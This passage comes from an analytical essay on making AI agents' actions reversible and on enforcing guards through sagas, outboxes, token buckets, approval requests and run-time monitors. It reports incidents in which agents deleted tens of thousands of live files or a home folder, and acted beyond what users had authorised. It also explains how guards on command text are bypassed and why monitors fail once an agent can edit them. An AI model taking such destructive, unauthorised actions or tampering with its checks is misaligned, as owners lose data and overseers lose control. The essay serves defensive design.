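|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file, fetching a web page |
| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag |
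| Compensable | Nothing restores the earlier state exactly, but another action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction; booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment, deleting unique data without a backup |

The name of the first class, "idempotent", is misleading. In computing, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and the formula in *Revisable by Design* expresses that definition. Deleting a file satisfies the formula but changes the world, so a developer should go by the words "leaves the world unchanged" instead. Even fetching a web page may not meet that description, because the request reaches somebody else's server. The blogger miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, notes that an agent's search queries can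 reveal what its owner is planning. An agent that puts a password in a web address discloses the password, even if it only reads the page.

The second class pairs creating a file with deleting it. Deleting a newly created file restores the folder exactly if the name was free, but creating a file undoes a deletion only if someone kept the content. Suppose two otherwise identical folders each have a `paper.tex`, which contains a thesis in one and a shopping list in the other. Once `paper.tex` is deleted from both, the folders are identical, so no single action can restore both files. If the agent first saves the content elsewhere, the two cases remain distinct and the deletion is reversible. A guard therefore has to check for a copy when the delete is called, because a fixed list of tools and classes can't show whether one exists.

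The same theory defines a reversibility ratio for a task T:

ρ(T) = (number of idempotent and reversible tools) / (number of tools available)

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent can list files, read them, move them to a wastebasket, email their owner and empty the wastebasket. Three of the five tools are idempotent or reversible, so the ratio is 0.6. Giving the agent five more read-only tools raises the ratio to 0.8, but the agent can still empty the wastebasket as easily as before.

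The ratio is based on which tools an agent has, regardless of how often it uses each one. *Revisable by Design* claims that a run of n actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that cannot simply be undone, which would be eight in a run of 20 with a ratio of 0.6. That follows only if the agent uses the tools that take such actions at least in proportion to their number. An agent that reads 19 files and then empties the wastebasket has taken only one such action, but that action may destroy the thesis.

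The classes are more useful for deciding how far to go back when the user changes an instruction halfway through a task. The proposed rule is to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, return to the step just before it, and reverse or compensate for everything since. In simulated tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the rule discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. A separate instance of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5, and the two methods were about equal, at 3.07 and 3.17. Continuing under the new instruction without undoing anything scored 2.78.

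Little work was wasted partly because the test gave the new instruction immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action, which it contradicted, so there was usually only one step to undo. The rule also used more tokens than starting again, about 137,000 per run against 117,000. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the new instruction (2.08) and worse than starting again (2.48). All the tools were simulated, so the tests don't show whether a real hotel would accept the cancellation.

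### Sagas

Compensation comes from database research. A database can group several changes into a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. A transaction that lasts for hours can keep records locked all that time and delay shorter jobs that need them. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking such a job into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the steps already completed.

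Let T₁ to Tₙ be the steps and Cᵢ the compensation for step Tᵢ. If step k fails without leaving any effect, the program will have run

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ₋₁, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

The compensations run in reverse order, as in linear undo. An agent that opens an account with a hotel and then books a room through it has to cancel the booking before closing the account.

In a saga, unlike in a single transaction, other people can see and act on each step as soon as it finishes. If an agent books the last room in a hotel and cancels an hour later, the room is free again, but a family that wanted it may have gone elsewhere.

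*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies the method to agents. It logs every tool call as pending before running it, then marks it as completed or failed. After an error, it looks up the compensating tool for each logged call and takes the details it needs, such as a booking reference, from the original request and reply. If it finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. This is dangerous because tools with permanent effects are the least likely to have a compensating tool. A tool that wipes a storage volume would count as harmless because nobody can write a tool that reverses it. A safer program would treat an unlisted tool as irreversible until a developer classified it.

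It can also be unclear whether a failed call took effect. If a booking request times out, the hotel may have received it even though the reply was lost. The program should check whether the booking exists before it retries or moves on to the compensations. Compensations can fail too, for instance when a refund service is offline. The program then has to keep trying, so each compensation should be safe to repeat. If one keeps failing, the program should alert a person.

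### Why the irreversible step should come last

Suppose an agent has to book a flight, a hotel and a car, and the trip is worthwhile only if it gets all three. The prices and probabilities are invented, and whether one booking fails doesn't affect the chance that another will.

| Booking | Price | Lost if cancelled | Chance that booking fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, non-refundable | €400 | €400 | 8% |
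| Hotel | €300 | Nothing | 10% |
| Car | €90 | €15 | 5% |

If the agent books the flight first, it loses €400 whenever the flight succeeds and either of the other bookings then fails. The expected loss is

0.92 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) × €400 ≈ €53

If it books the hotel, then the car and then the flight, it loses money only when the first two succeed and the flight fails. It then pays €15 to cancel the car, so the expected loss is

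0.90 × 0.95 × 0.08 × €15 ≈ €1

Both cases have the same bookings on the same terms, in a different order. The travel task in *Revisable by Design* follows the same principle by putting payments after the searches, drafts and bookings. This order also gives the user more time to change the plan at no cost.

When two steps are irreversible, the agent should start with the cheaper one if it is also more likely to fail. Suppose the traveller wants only the flight and a non-refundable €100 concert ticket, which has a 30% chance of being sold out. Buying the flight first has an expected loss of 0.92 × 0.30 × €400, or about €110. Buying the ticket first reduces the expected loss to 0.70 × 0.08 × €100, or about €6. If the airline will hold a seat for a day without payment, the agent can avoid most of the remaining risk.

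Steps that an agent can retry until they succeed may come after the irreversible one, such as emailing the itinerary after paying for the flight. If the agent sent the email earlier and the flight sold out, it would have to send a correction. A disk-cleaning agent should copy the files, check the copies and tell the owner before it deletes anything.

### Delaying the effect

A developer can often make an irreversible action cancellable by separating the request from its effect. An email in an outbox is only a record on the sender's system, so the agent can withdraw it by deleting the record. Once the email is sent, the agent can't undo it. Drafts, scheduled payments and tentative calendar events work the same way.

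For files, the equivalent is soft delete:

1. The delete command hides the file and records the time, but keeps the content.
2. A restore command makes the file visible again.
3. After a waiting period, a separate program checks that nobody has restored the file and then destroys the content.

The agent must not be able to run the third step early, for instance by emptying the wastebasket when it sees that the disk is still full.

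Delay helps only if someone notices the mistake and cancels the action in time. If D is the time until someone notices, R the time needed to cancel, and W the waiting period, the condition is

D + R < W

According to miclchen, Gmail allows 30 seconds to take back an email, while Google Calendar keeps deleted events in its trash for 30 days. Thirty seconds suits a person who spots a wrong address just after clicking "send". But suppose an agent sends emails all day and its owner checks them once an hour. If mistakes are equally likely at any moment and cancelling takes ten seconds, the owner can stop only those made in the 20 seconds before a check, or about 0.6% of them. If the outbox held each email for 65 minutes, the owner could stop every mistake they recognised, even if cancelling took almost five minutes.

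A longer wait can make an urgent reply too late to be useful, and a bid held past its deadline is lost for good. The agent may also treat a held email as sent and follow up on a message the recipient has never seen. The harness can report the email as pending, but the agent then has to plan for both approval and rejection by the owner.

Delay doesn't help with effects that occur before cancellation. A calendar invitation may sit in the calendar for 30 days, but the guests see its title and description at once. If the description contains somebody's salary, deleting the event doesn't undo the disclosure, so the harness has to hold the invitation before it goes out. A leaked access token is easier to deal with because its issuer can cancel it, though someone may already have used it.

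### How much research covers rollback

Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 (about 6%) had any rollback mechanism, while 269 covered retrieving stored information. None of the works from before 2025 had rollback, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026.

The 27 works cover three kinds of rollback. Internal rollback reverts something the agent has stored, such as a wrong note in its memory. Workflow rollback compensates for a partly finished task, as a saga does. External rollback tries to undo an effect that has already reached the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues don't give separate counts, but they say external rollback is rarer than the total suggests.

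The figure of 27 is approximate. Two people who independently classified a sample of 236 works agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as having rollback. The collection also includes works on topics such as long documents and memory tests, where rollback has little use, so the 6% is not an estimate of the share of agents in use that can undo their actions. The gap between 27 and 269 is still too large to be due to classification errors.

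### Transactions for tool calls

Several research systems treat an agent's whole task as a transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines such a transaction as a bounded series of steps that takes effect only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves certain invariants. Otherwise, the system rolls back the agent's actions or compensates for them.

GoEX, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in 2024, was an early runtime of this kind. It let people judge an action after seeing its result, and relied on undo and limits on possible damage. Later systems cover longer tasks. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM (2025) prepares compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse after a failure. A language model generates the recovery logic, which adds the risk that a compensating action is wrong. STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services,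 keeps a stack of the actions it has taken and reverses them if a severity measure shows that they made things worse. According to miclchen, it also refuses destructive actions that it can't recover from, such as deleting a database, and has the agent find another way or ask a person.

A more recent system, described by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, combines rollback with delay. It intercepts each tool call and handles the task as follows:

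1. It applies file changes to a shadow copy. The agent sees its own changes, but nobody else does.
2. It puts outgoing messages and requests in an outbox.
3. It records which results the agent used to produce each later file or message.
4. At the end, it checks the whole task against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the system's policies.
5. If the task passes, it copies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. If not, it discards both.

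Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each call separately could miss. For example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and sends the summary to a group chat. Each step is ordinary, but together they may disclose the key. In another case, a cleanup command stays inside its permitted folder but deletes far more files than the policy allows. Cordon discards the deletions before they reach the real folder.

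Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. With no guard, all 45 harmful effects went through. Programs modelled on existing defences stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed the other 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. This is a good result, but the test suits Cordon because Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of harm it checks for. They also tried only one type of existing defence on each task, so a combination of defences might have stopped more than 14.

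They also compared Cordon's rollback with git on five scripted failures, each run three times.

| Method | Typical rollback time | Typical number of leftover differences | Runs that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 22 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore left behind files that git wasn't tracking, and git reset and clean failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. Cordon lost its speed advantage when the timing included the failed step and the check afterwards. Its full recovery took about 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111 for git, because Cordon does more of its work before anything goes wrong.

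Cordon appears to have little effect on harmless work. The agent completed 90.0% of customer-service tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference within normal variation. It completed every command-line task either way, so those tasks were too easy to reveal a small loss.

Before running a command, Cordon makes a shadow copy of the working folder. Copying takes longer for a larger folder and may be impossible on a nearly full disk, so this method is better suited to working on code than to working on a full disk.

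Cordon can't recall a message after it leaves the outbox. If the system crashes while sending one, it may be unable to determine whether the message went out. It resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves a record for someone to investigate. The message may therefore never arrive, but for a payment that is usually better than paying twice. Cordon offers no protection for tools whose effects it can't observe.

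*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any policy allowing an outside action should also specify that action's compensation, and identifies rollback as the area where current systems fall furthest short of its design. Developers can run sagas on existing workflow engines, such as AWS Step Functions and Camunda, but someone still has to write the compensations. Compensation is harder when several agents work at once. If one agent books a meeting room and another invites 30 people to it, the first can't simply cancel the booking when its own task fails.

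An outbox also can't hold a request until the end of a task if the agent needs the response sooner. For example, a hotel issues a confirmation number only after it receives the booking, and the agent may need that number for a visa form. The developer then has to release the booking partway through the task and define a compensating action for it, as in a saga.

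## Limits on scope, number and rate, and approval by a person

Even when an effect can't be undone, a guard can limit how much of it an agent causes. Such a limit doesn't require checking individual files, so it helps when each deletion looks acceptable but together they cause damage.

The owner of the full disk could let the agent delete files only inside `/data/old`, at most 500 of them, no faster than a set rate, and only until six o'clock. If the folder holds S files, the cap is M, and the rate limit allows R deletions before the permission expires, the agent can delete at most

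min(S, M, R)

If a folder holds 10,000 files, the cap is 500 deletions and the rate limit allows 3,650 in the time available, the agent can delete at most 500 files. Halving the cap would halve that maximum, but loosening the rate limit would not change it.

### Telescript's permits

General Magic, the company behind Telescript, gave its travelling agents several of these limits in the 1990s. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes the permit each agent carried, which listed the instructions the agent could use, such as the one for creating other agents, and set maximums for its lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and its amount of computation. According to *More crypto in real life* (1994), a mailing-list post, the permit protected users from paying for a faulty, runaway agent, and the companies hosting agents from malicious ones.

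A Telescript agent's owner, the service it was visiting and the operator of the computers could each assign it a permit, and it could do only what all three allowed. An agent that created others also had to share its computation budget with them. *Info on Telescript* calls secure permits crucial for preventing agents from cloning themselves until the machine crashed. The sharing rule is still useful, because if a coding agent starts ten subagents and each has its own limit of 500 deletions, together they can make 5,000.

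Telescript blocked an agent that tried a forbidden instruction, but destroyed one that exceeded its lifetime, size or computation budget. Heckman and Wobbrock objected that this made agents less flexible. White's sample program sends an agent to a warehouse to wait for a price to fall. If the agent's lifetime ran out there, its owner would never learn the price.

White's program avoids this with a second, lower limit. The agent restricts itself to 90% of its time and computation. When it exceeds that limit, Telescript notifies it instead of destroying it, and the agent uses the remaining 10% to get home. Similarly, a disk-cleaning agent with an hour to work could stop deleting files after 54 minutes and use the last six to finish any copy in progress and report to its owner.

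### The token bucket

A common way to limit a rate is a token bucket. The bucket holds at most B tokens and starts full. It gains r tokens a second until it is full again, and each deletion uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait. In any period of t seconds, the agent starts with at most B tokens and gains at most rt, so it can make no more than

B + rt

deletions. With B = 50 and r = 1, an agent can delete 50 log files at once, but no more than 110 files in a minute.

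The owner can choose the settings based on how long a mistake might go unnoticed and how many lost files would be tolerable. If the owner checks on the agent once an hour and could tolerate losing 150 files, the limit could allow a burst of 50 deletions plus another 100 spread over the hour, or one every 36 seconds. At that rate, clearing 7,000 cache files would take almost three days.

### The report of 48,000 deleted files

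In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post was no longer online when TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covered it on 25 September.

TechRadar's *I broke something* gives more of his account. The project was software for analysing historical stock-options data. He gave the agent eleven repairs and told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test copy. The old test copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, and these pointed to the live files.

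According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a Python script to remove the old copy. The script guarded against symbolic links but not junctions, which are a different kind of link, so it followed them and deleted what it found. It removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. It also deleted the stored contents and history in the local git repository, so git could still list 7,221 paths but could not restore the files. The agent noticed the damage itself and told the developer that it had broken something.

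All of this is the developer's allegation, supported by logs he published. The news stories repeat his post, so they aren't independent confirmation, and Anthropic is not known to have confirmed it. The mechanism is at least plausible, because a deletion script that follows links will do this.

If the figures are right, the script deleted live files at about 468 a second. A token bucket with B = 50 and r = 1 would have allowed at most 50 + 103 = 153 deletions in those 103 seconds, including the intended ones. But the limit would have had to apply to each file deleted. A limit on the agent's tool calls would have made no difference, because the script could delete thousands of files in one command.

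The bucket would only have slowed the script, which, left alone, would still have deleted all 55,550 files in about 15 hours. That is a danger if the agent works over a weekend. The limit would also have stretched the legitimate deletion of 7,332 files to two hours. An expiry time of ten minutes would not have interrupted the original run, which took 103 seconds.

A cap on deletions would have worked better. If the agent had first counted the files in the test copy without following links, the guard could have stopped the script after 7,332 deletions, although some of those might have been live files. A scope limit could have prevented the whole loss by checking the real location of each file and refusing to delete any outside the test copy.

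### Counting value instead of files

White's paper uses file deletion to show why travelling agents are efficient. A user's computer exchanges 2(n + 1) messages with a distant server to delete n files one at a time, but needs only one message to send an agent to do the job. A limit on the number of messages would therefore restrict how many files the older method could delete, but not how many the agent could.

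Shell commands have the same problem. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, and its last two characters stand for the user's home folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a similar loss in 2026. Claude was testing whether a cleanup script would recognise the home folder as dangerous to delete. The script did, but the test's own cleanup used the same variable name and deleted the folder. The developer recovered most of his data from other records.

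A limit on the number of files or gigabytes deleted could have stopped both deletions partway. It is less useful when one item holds everything, as in the PocketOS case, where a single call deleted a whole volume. Size is also a poor measure of value, because a thesis may take up two megabytes while a worthless cache takes up fifty gigabytes.

The token bucket can limit the value of what the agent deletes if the number of tokens each deletion uses depends on what would be lost. For example, deleting a file that a program can regenerate might use no tokens, deleting a file with a verified copy might use one, and deleting an only copy or a file of unknown value might use 100. Deleting a volume would use as many tokens as deleting everything on it. With B = 50, the agent could clear caches freely and delete 50 files with verified copies at once. It could never delete an only copy, however long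 it waited, because the bucket never holds 100 tokens.

This depends on someone rating the harm of each action correctly, and a thesis saved in a cache folder would again have no protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale that could help with this, though Anthropic used it to grade past sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and company-wide irreversible harm, such as leaking all the source code, scores 10. Deleting a few database rows can thus count as more harmful than overwriting thousands of scratch files.

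### What an approval request must show

Sometimes the owner wants to delete the only copy of some data. Requiring approval lets a person allow this, but the approval should cover only the action that the person has understood. A request that shows only the command Willison quotes relies on the reader to notice `~/` at the end. A better request would state that the command deletes every file in the home folder.

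| What the request shows | A mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The real location of every target, after following links and expanding wildcards | A test folder leads to live files |
| The number of files, their total size and the most valuable ones | The command deletes 55,550 files instead of 7,332 |
| Who owns the files and which system they are on | The files belong to a colleague or to the live server |
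| Whether a copy exists, where it is and when it expires | The file is the only copy |
| The instruction that the agent is following | The owner meant something narrower |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples, adapted from the company's incident log, that show why the last row matters. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

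The harness should work out these facts itself instead of copying the agent's description, which could mislead a person in a hurry. Anthropic uses a separate model, called a classifier, to judge Claude Code's actions, and hides the agent's own messages from it so that they can't mislead the classifier in the same way.

A person's approval should cover only the listed files in their listed versions, and it should expire. Otherwise, an agent could use permission given on Monday to delete what the owner wrote on Tuesday. A person can approve a whole plan, such as one from Terraform, instead of making many small decisions, as long as the tool then carries out exactly that plan.

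### How often people approve

Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. It attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *The human in the loop illusion*, concluded from the 93% figure that the person approving requests was not a meaningful safety control.

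The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because if 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

Anthropic gathered better evidence in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

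The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real owner, although they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

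Data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. These data are harder to interpret because users were not randomly assigned to a mode and a model graded the sessions.

Many users avoid approval requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users give the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice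 lets the agent do almost anything. Such a rule would have let the script in the 48,000-file report run without an approval request.

### Asking only about irreversible actions

An agent can request approval only for actions that nobody can undo. A mistake in a reversible action does little harm, and people may read requests more carefully when they are rare. Claude Code's auto mode follows a similar principle. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because users can review the edits through version control. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, and blocks those it considers dangerous and unauthorised. Claude then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the program goes back to manual approval, or stops if nobody is there to ask.

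Reducing the number of approval requests may not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The requests also have to show a command's consequences more clearly.

The main objection is that a dangerous request may be misclassified, so the person never sees it. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, Anthropic's classifier let 17% through. In these cases it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For instance, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

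Suppose a classifier misses a share q of dangerous actions. Let a be the share that a person catches when asked about everything, and b the share they catch among the fewer requests that the classifier passes on. Asking selectively is better if

(1 − q) × b > a

With the testers' figures of 5% for a and 17% for b, for example, selective requests would catch more dangerous actions than requests about everything as long as the classifier missed less than about 70% of them. For a careful reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous actions when asked about everything and 95% when asked less often, selective requests would catch more only if the classifier missed less than about 5%. Anthropic accepts this point and advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

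Editing a project file, like deleting one, may be irreversible if git has no copy of the old version. Anthropic now gives the classifier the repository's status before commands such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard uncommitted work.

Asking for approval only when an action is irreversible also saves little effort if few writes can be restored exactly, as in Waghmare and Sufi's replay. Copying files before deletion would help, because more deletions would be reversible and would not need approval. Treating every unknown action as irreversible is safer for any one action, but it adds requests, and after 50 requests the testers caught only one dangerous command in 20.

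## Where a guard is enforced

Developers can put a guard in the agent's instructions, in the tool it calls, in the shell, in the file system or in an outside service. A rule such as "never delete the only copy of a file" stops different deletions depending on where it is enforced. Heckman and Wobbrock imagined a housekeeping agent that refused an intruder's command to delete everything. Its guard checked the text of the command, so the intruder got past it by having the agent run a program named `save` that did the same thing.

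A guard on the deletion itself would have stopped both. On a Unix computer, `rm`, `save` and a Python script all delete a file through a system call, which is a request to the operating system. A guard at that point applies whichever program made the request.

A guard on operations needs a complete list of the operations that have the effect it guards against. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if someone has identified every way to send a message, including obscure ones. For destroying a file, the list includes removing its name, moving another file on top of it, cutting its length to zero and writing over its contents. That list is fairly short, but there is no limit to the number of scripts that can carry out these operations.

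### Five places for a guard

| Place | What the guard can check | What gets past it | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The whole conversation, including what the owner wants | Anything the model does anyway | Anyone whose text reaches the model |
| The tool | The file named in the call, and whether the agent has read it | Deletions through any other tool | The developer, or a user who enables another tool |
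| The shell | The text of each command | Scripts and renamed programs | A user who approves commands in advance |
| The file system | Every removal or overwriting of a local file | Data on other computers | An administrator |
| The outside service | Every request, and the credential that came with it | Local files, and requests with too powerful a credential | The service's operator or the account's owner |

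Instructions can take the owner's purpose into account, so they are useful for choosing between two caches, but they are unreliable for blocking an action. *Parallax* points out that a model processes its safety instructions the same way as untrusted text, such as a web page, and that long conversations make the model easier to manipulate. The PocketOS agent broke its written rules even though no attacker was involved.

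Models refuse many harmful requests. In preliminary tests for *Parallax*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request in the tests, with or without safety instructions, but a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files. These requests were attacks, however, and an agent that wrongly believes a folder is disposable has no reason to refuse to delete it.

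The tool is a good place to enforce the read requirement because it can record which version of each file the agent has read. A guard in the shell covers more actions but has less information about them. The guard can replace variables in a command with their values before checking it, but the command `python clean.py` doesn't show what the script will delete.

In the file system, the simplest guard is a permission. Unix normally lets a program remove a file only if it can write to the folder, and overwrite a file only if it can write to the file itself. The owner can therefore run the agent under an account that cannot write to the thesis folder. But if the agent has to edit the thesis, it needs permission to write to the file, and that permission also lets it erase all the text, so files that the agent may edit also need snapshots.

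An outside service can apply its rule to every program that contacts it, but it relies on the sender's credential to decide what the sender may do. The safest arrangement is to give the agent a credential that cannot delete anything and give only the guard one that can.

These guards can work together. Schneider recommends dividing a large policy into smaller ones and having each part of the system enforce the rules about its own events. Enforcing a rule then requires trusting only the part that enforces it. When several guards check the same action, it goes ahead only if all of them allow it. Adding a guard therefore never allows an action that another guard would block, but it can block more legitimate work.

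### Liability for leaving out a guard

In the 1999 scenario, the user considers suing the agent's maker for failing to protect against the renamed command. Heckman and Wobbrock explain that most US states then considered a product's design defective if the risk could have been eliminated without seriously reducing its usefulness. Some states instead required the product to be as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A few accepted either a feasible alternative design or a failure to meet consumers' expectations as proof of a defect.

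A guard on the effect looks like a feasible alternative, because the agent could still delete files that have a copy. But the user would have to prove that it was feasible, which could be difficult. This kind of liability also applied only to tangible products. A mass-market agent would probably have qualified as one, but an agent written for a single client might not have. Most states excluded purely financial losses as well.

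A designer could also be liable for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. One common test compares the burden of preventing an injury (B) with its probability (P) and its size (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of destroying data worth €20,000 to its user. The expected loss is €20 a year, so by this test the designer should include any effective guard that costs less than that per user. Following common practice is not a complete defence. Heckman and Wobbrock expected the standard of care to rise as agent design improved, which would make omitting a well-known guard harder to justify.

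The user's own conduct also affects how much they can recover. One example is a user who ignores a written warning, installs a test version of an agent on the wrong kind of computer and loses everything on the hard drive. If a court assigned 90% of the fault to the user, some states would let the user recover 10% of the loss and others would allow nothing. A court might treat an owner who switched off a guard similarly.

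They also report that the defence "my agent did it" had not succeeded in court. It failed again in 2024, when a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It covers the destruction of data, except data used for professional purposes, so it could help someone who lost family photographs but not a company that lost its customer database.

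### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A run-time monitor checks a program's actions as it runs. Schneider studied monitors that stop a program just before it breaks a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. Once a sequence of actions has broken such a rule, nothing the program does later can repair the violation. If P(τ) means that the sequence τ obeys the rule, then

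if P(τ) is false, P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ

Any violation must also become apparent after a finite number of steps.

Reading before deleting is a safety property. A monitor can mark each file as "unread" or "read". When the agent reads a file, the monitor marks it "read", and when someone else changes the file, the monitor marks it "unread" again. If the agent tries to delete an unread file, the monitor blocks the deletion.

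Of Weld and Etzioni's two planning constraints, only `dont-disturb` is a safety property, because it must hold after every action. `restore` lets the agent uncompress a mail file as long as it compresses the file again before finishing. A monitor that stopped the agent when it uncompressed the file would block legitimate work. If the monitor waited and the agent finished without compressing the file, stopping the agent would achieve nothing.

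Such a monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a rule might require the agent to restore a file within an hour of its owner's request. The monitor can stop the agent, but that would not prevent the deadline from passing.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can do more than stop a program. They modelled each one as an automaton, an abstract machine that moves between states as it receives the program's actions.

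| Monitor | What it can do | In the disk example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Stop the program | Ends the agent's run when it tries to delete an only copy |
| Suppression automaton | Skip an action or stop the program | Skips that deletion and lets the agent continue |
| Insertion automaton | Add actions or stop the program | Copies the file before the deletion |
| Edit automaton | All of these | Copies the file, then skips the deletion if the copy failed |

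A guard that copies a file before deleting it inserts an extra action. In one example, a cable car passenger must show a ticket before or after boarding. The monitor inserts the action of showing the ticket before boarding, and it does no harm if the passenger shows it again later. An extra copy of a file is also harmless, apart from the storage it uses. But copying can fail, so a guard must also be able to skip the deletion.

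Ligatti and colleagues require that the actions leaving the monitor obey the rule, and that a program that already obeys it keep its original meaning. How much the extra powers help depends on how strictly the monitor must meet the second requirement. If it must pass on each permitted action before considering the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

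If the edit automaton can delay actions, it can enforce many more rules, including any rule that can be checked on a single run. It holds back the program's actions until they form a permitted sequence, then releases them. For instance, it can hold back a customer's order to take apples until the customer pays. Cordon's outbox works on the same principle, and both fail when the agent needs a response before it can continue.

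These results assume that the monitor can intercept every relevant action and block or change it, and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. If an agent can edit the monitor's code or data, the monitor can't reliably enforce anything.

### Separating the model from the tools

*Parallax*, published in April 2026, tries to meet the last condition by dividing an agent into two processes, which are separately running programs. The first runs the conversation with the language model. It can't open files or run commands, and it can use the network only to reach the model and the second process. The second process, called the engine, holds the tools and handles each request as follows:

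1. Fixed rules allow the action, block it or send it to a later check, based on the type of action and the file's location.
2. A set of 37 patterns and a small trained classifier look for signs of an attack. Either can block the request.
3. A second language model judges unclear requests. It receives the proposed action but not the conversation, and handles at most 100 requests a day by default.
4. A person decides any case that is still unclear. No answer within 300 seconds counts as a refusal.
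5. If the action is allowed but destructive, the engine first takes a snapshot.

The first process has no access to the engine's rules or snapshots, so it can't delete its own undo history to free disk space.

To simulate an agent under an attacker's complete control, the main test bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to the engine. With the default settings, the engine blocked 277 of them and allowed all 50 ordinary actions in a separate test. With the strictest settings, it blocked all 280 harmful calls but also 18 of the 50 ordinary actions. Most of these mistaken blocks came from the classifier, which was trained on attack texts, not file operations.

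The 98.9% success rate is probably too optimistic for new attacks. The developer found gaps in the first runs and added rules and 17 new patterns to close them before running the tests that produced the published figures. The sample of ordinary actions is also small, at 50. An engine that wrongly blocked 6% of such actions would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in the sample. The tests measure how well the engine blocks actions, but there are no results for restoring files from its snapshots.

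The engine has the same weakness as the 1999 agent. It checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. An agent can write `clean.py` in one request and run it in another without either request showing which files the script will delete, so the engine has no list of files to save first. Running scripts under an account that can't delete the owner's files would close this gap.

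Separating the engine from the model gives no protection if someone tampers with the engine or it has a serious fault.

### Deriving the rules from possible losses

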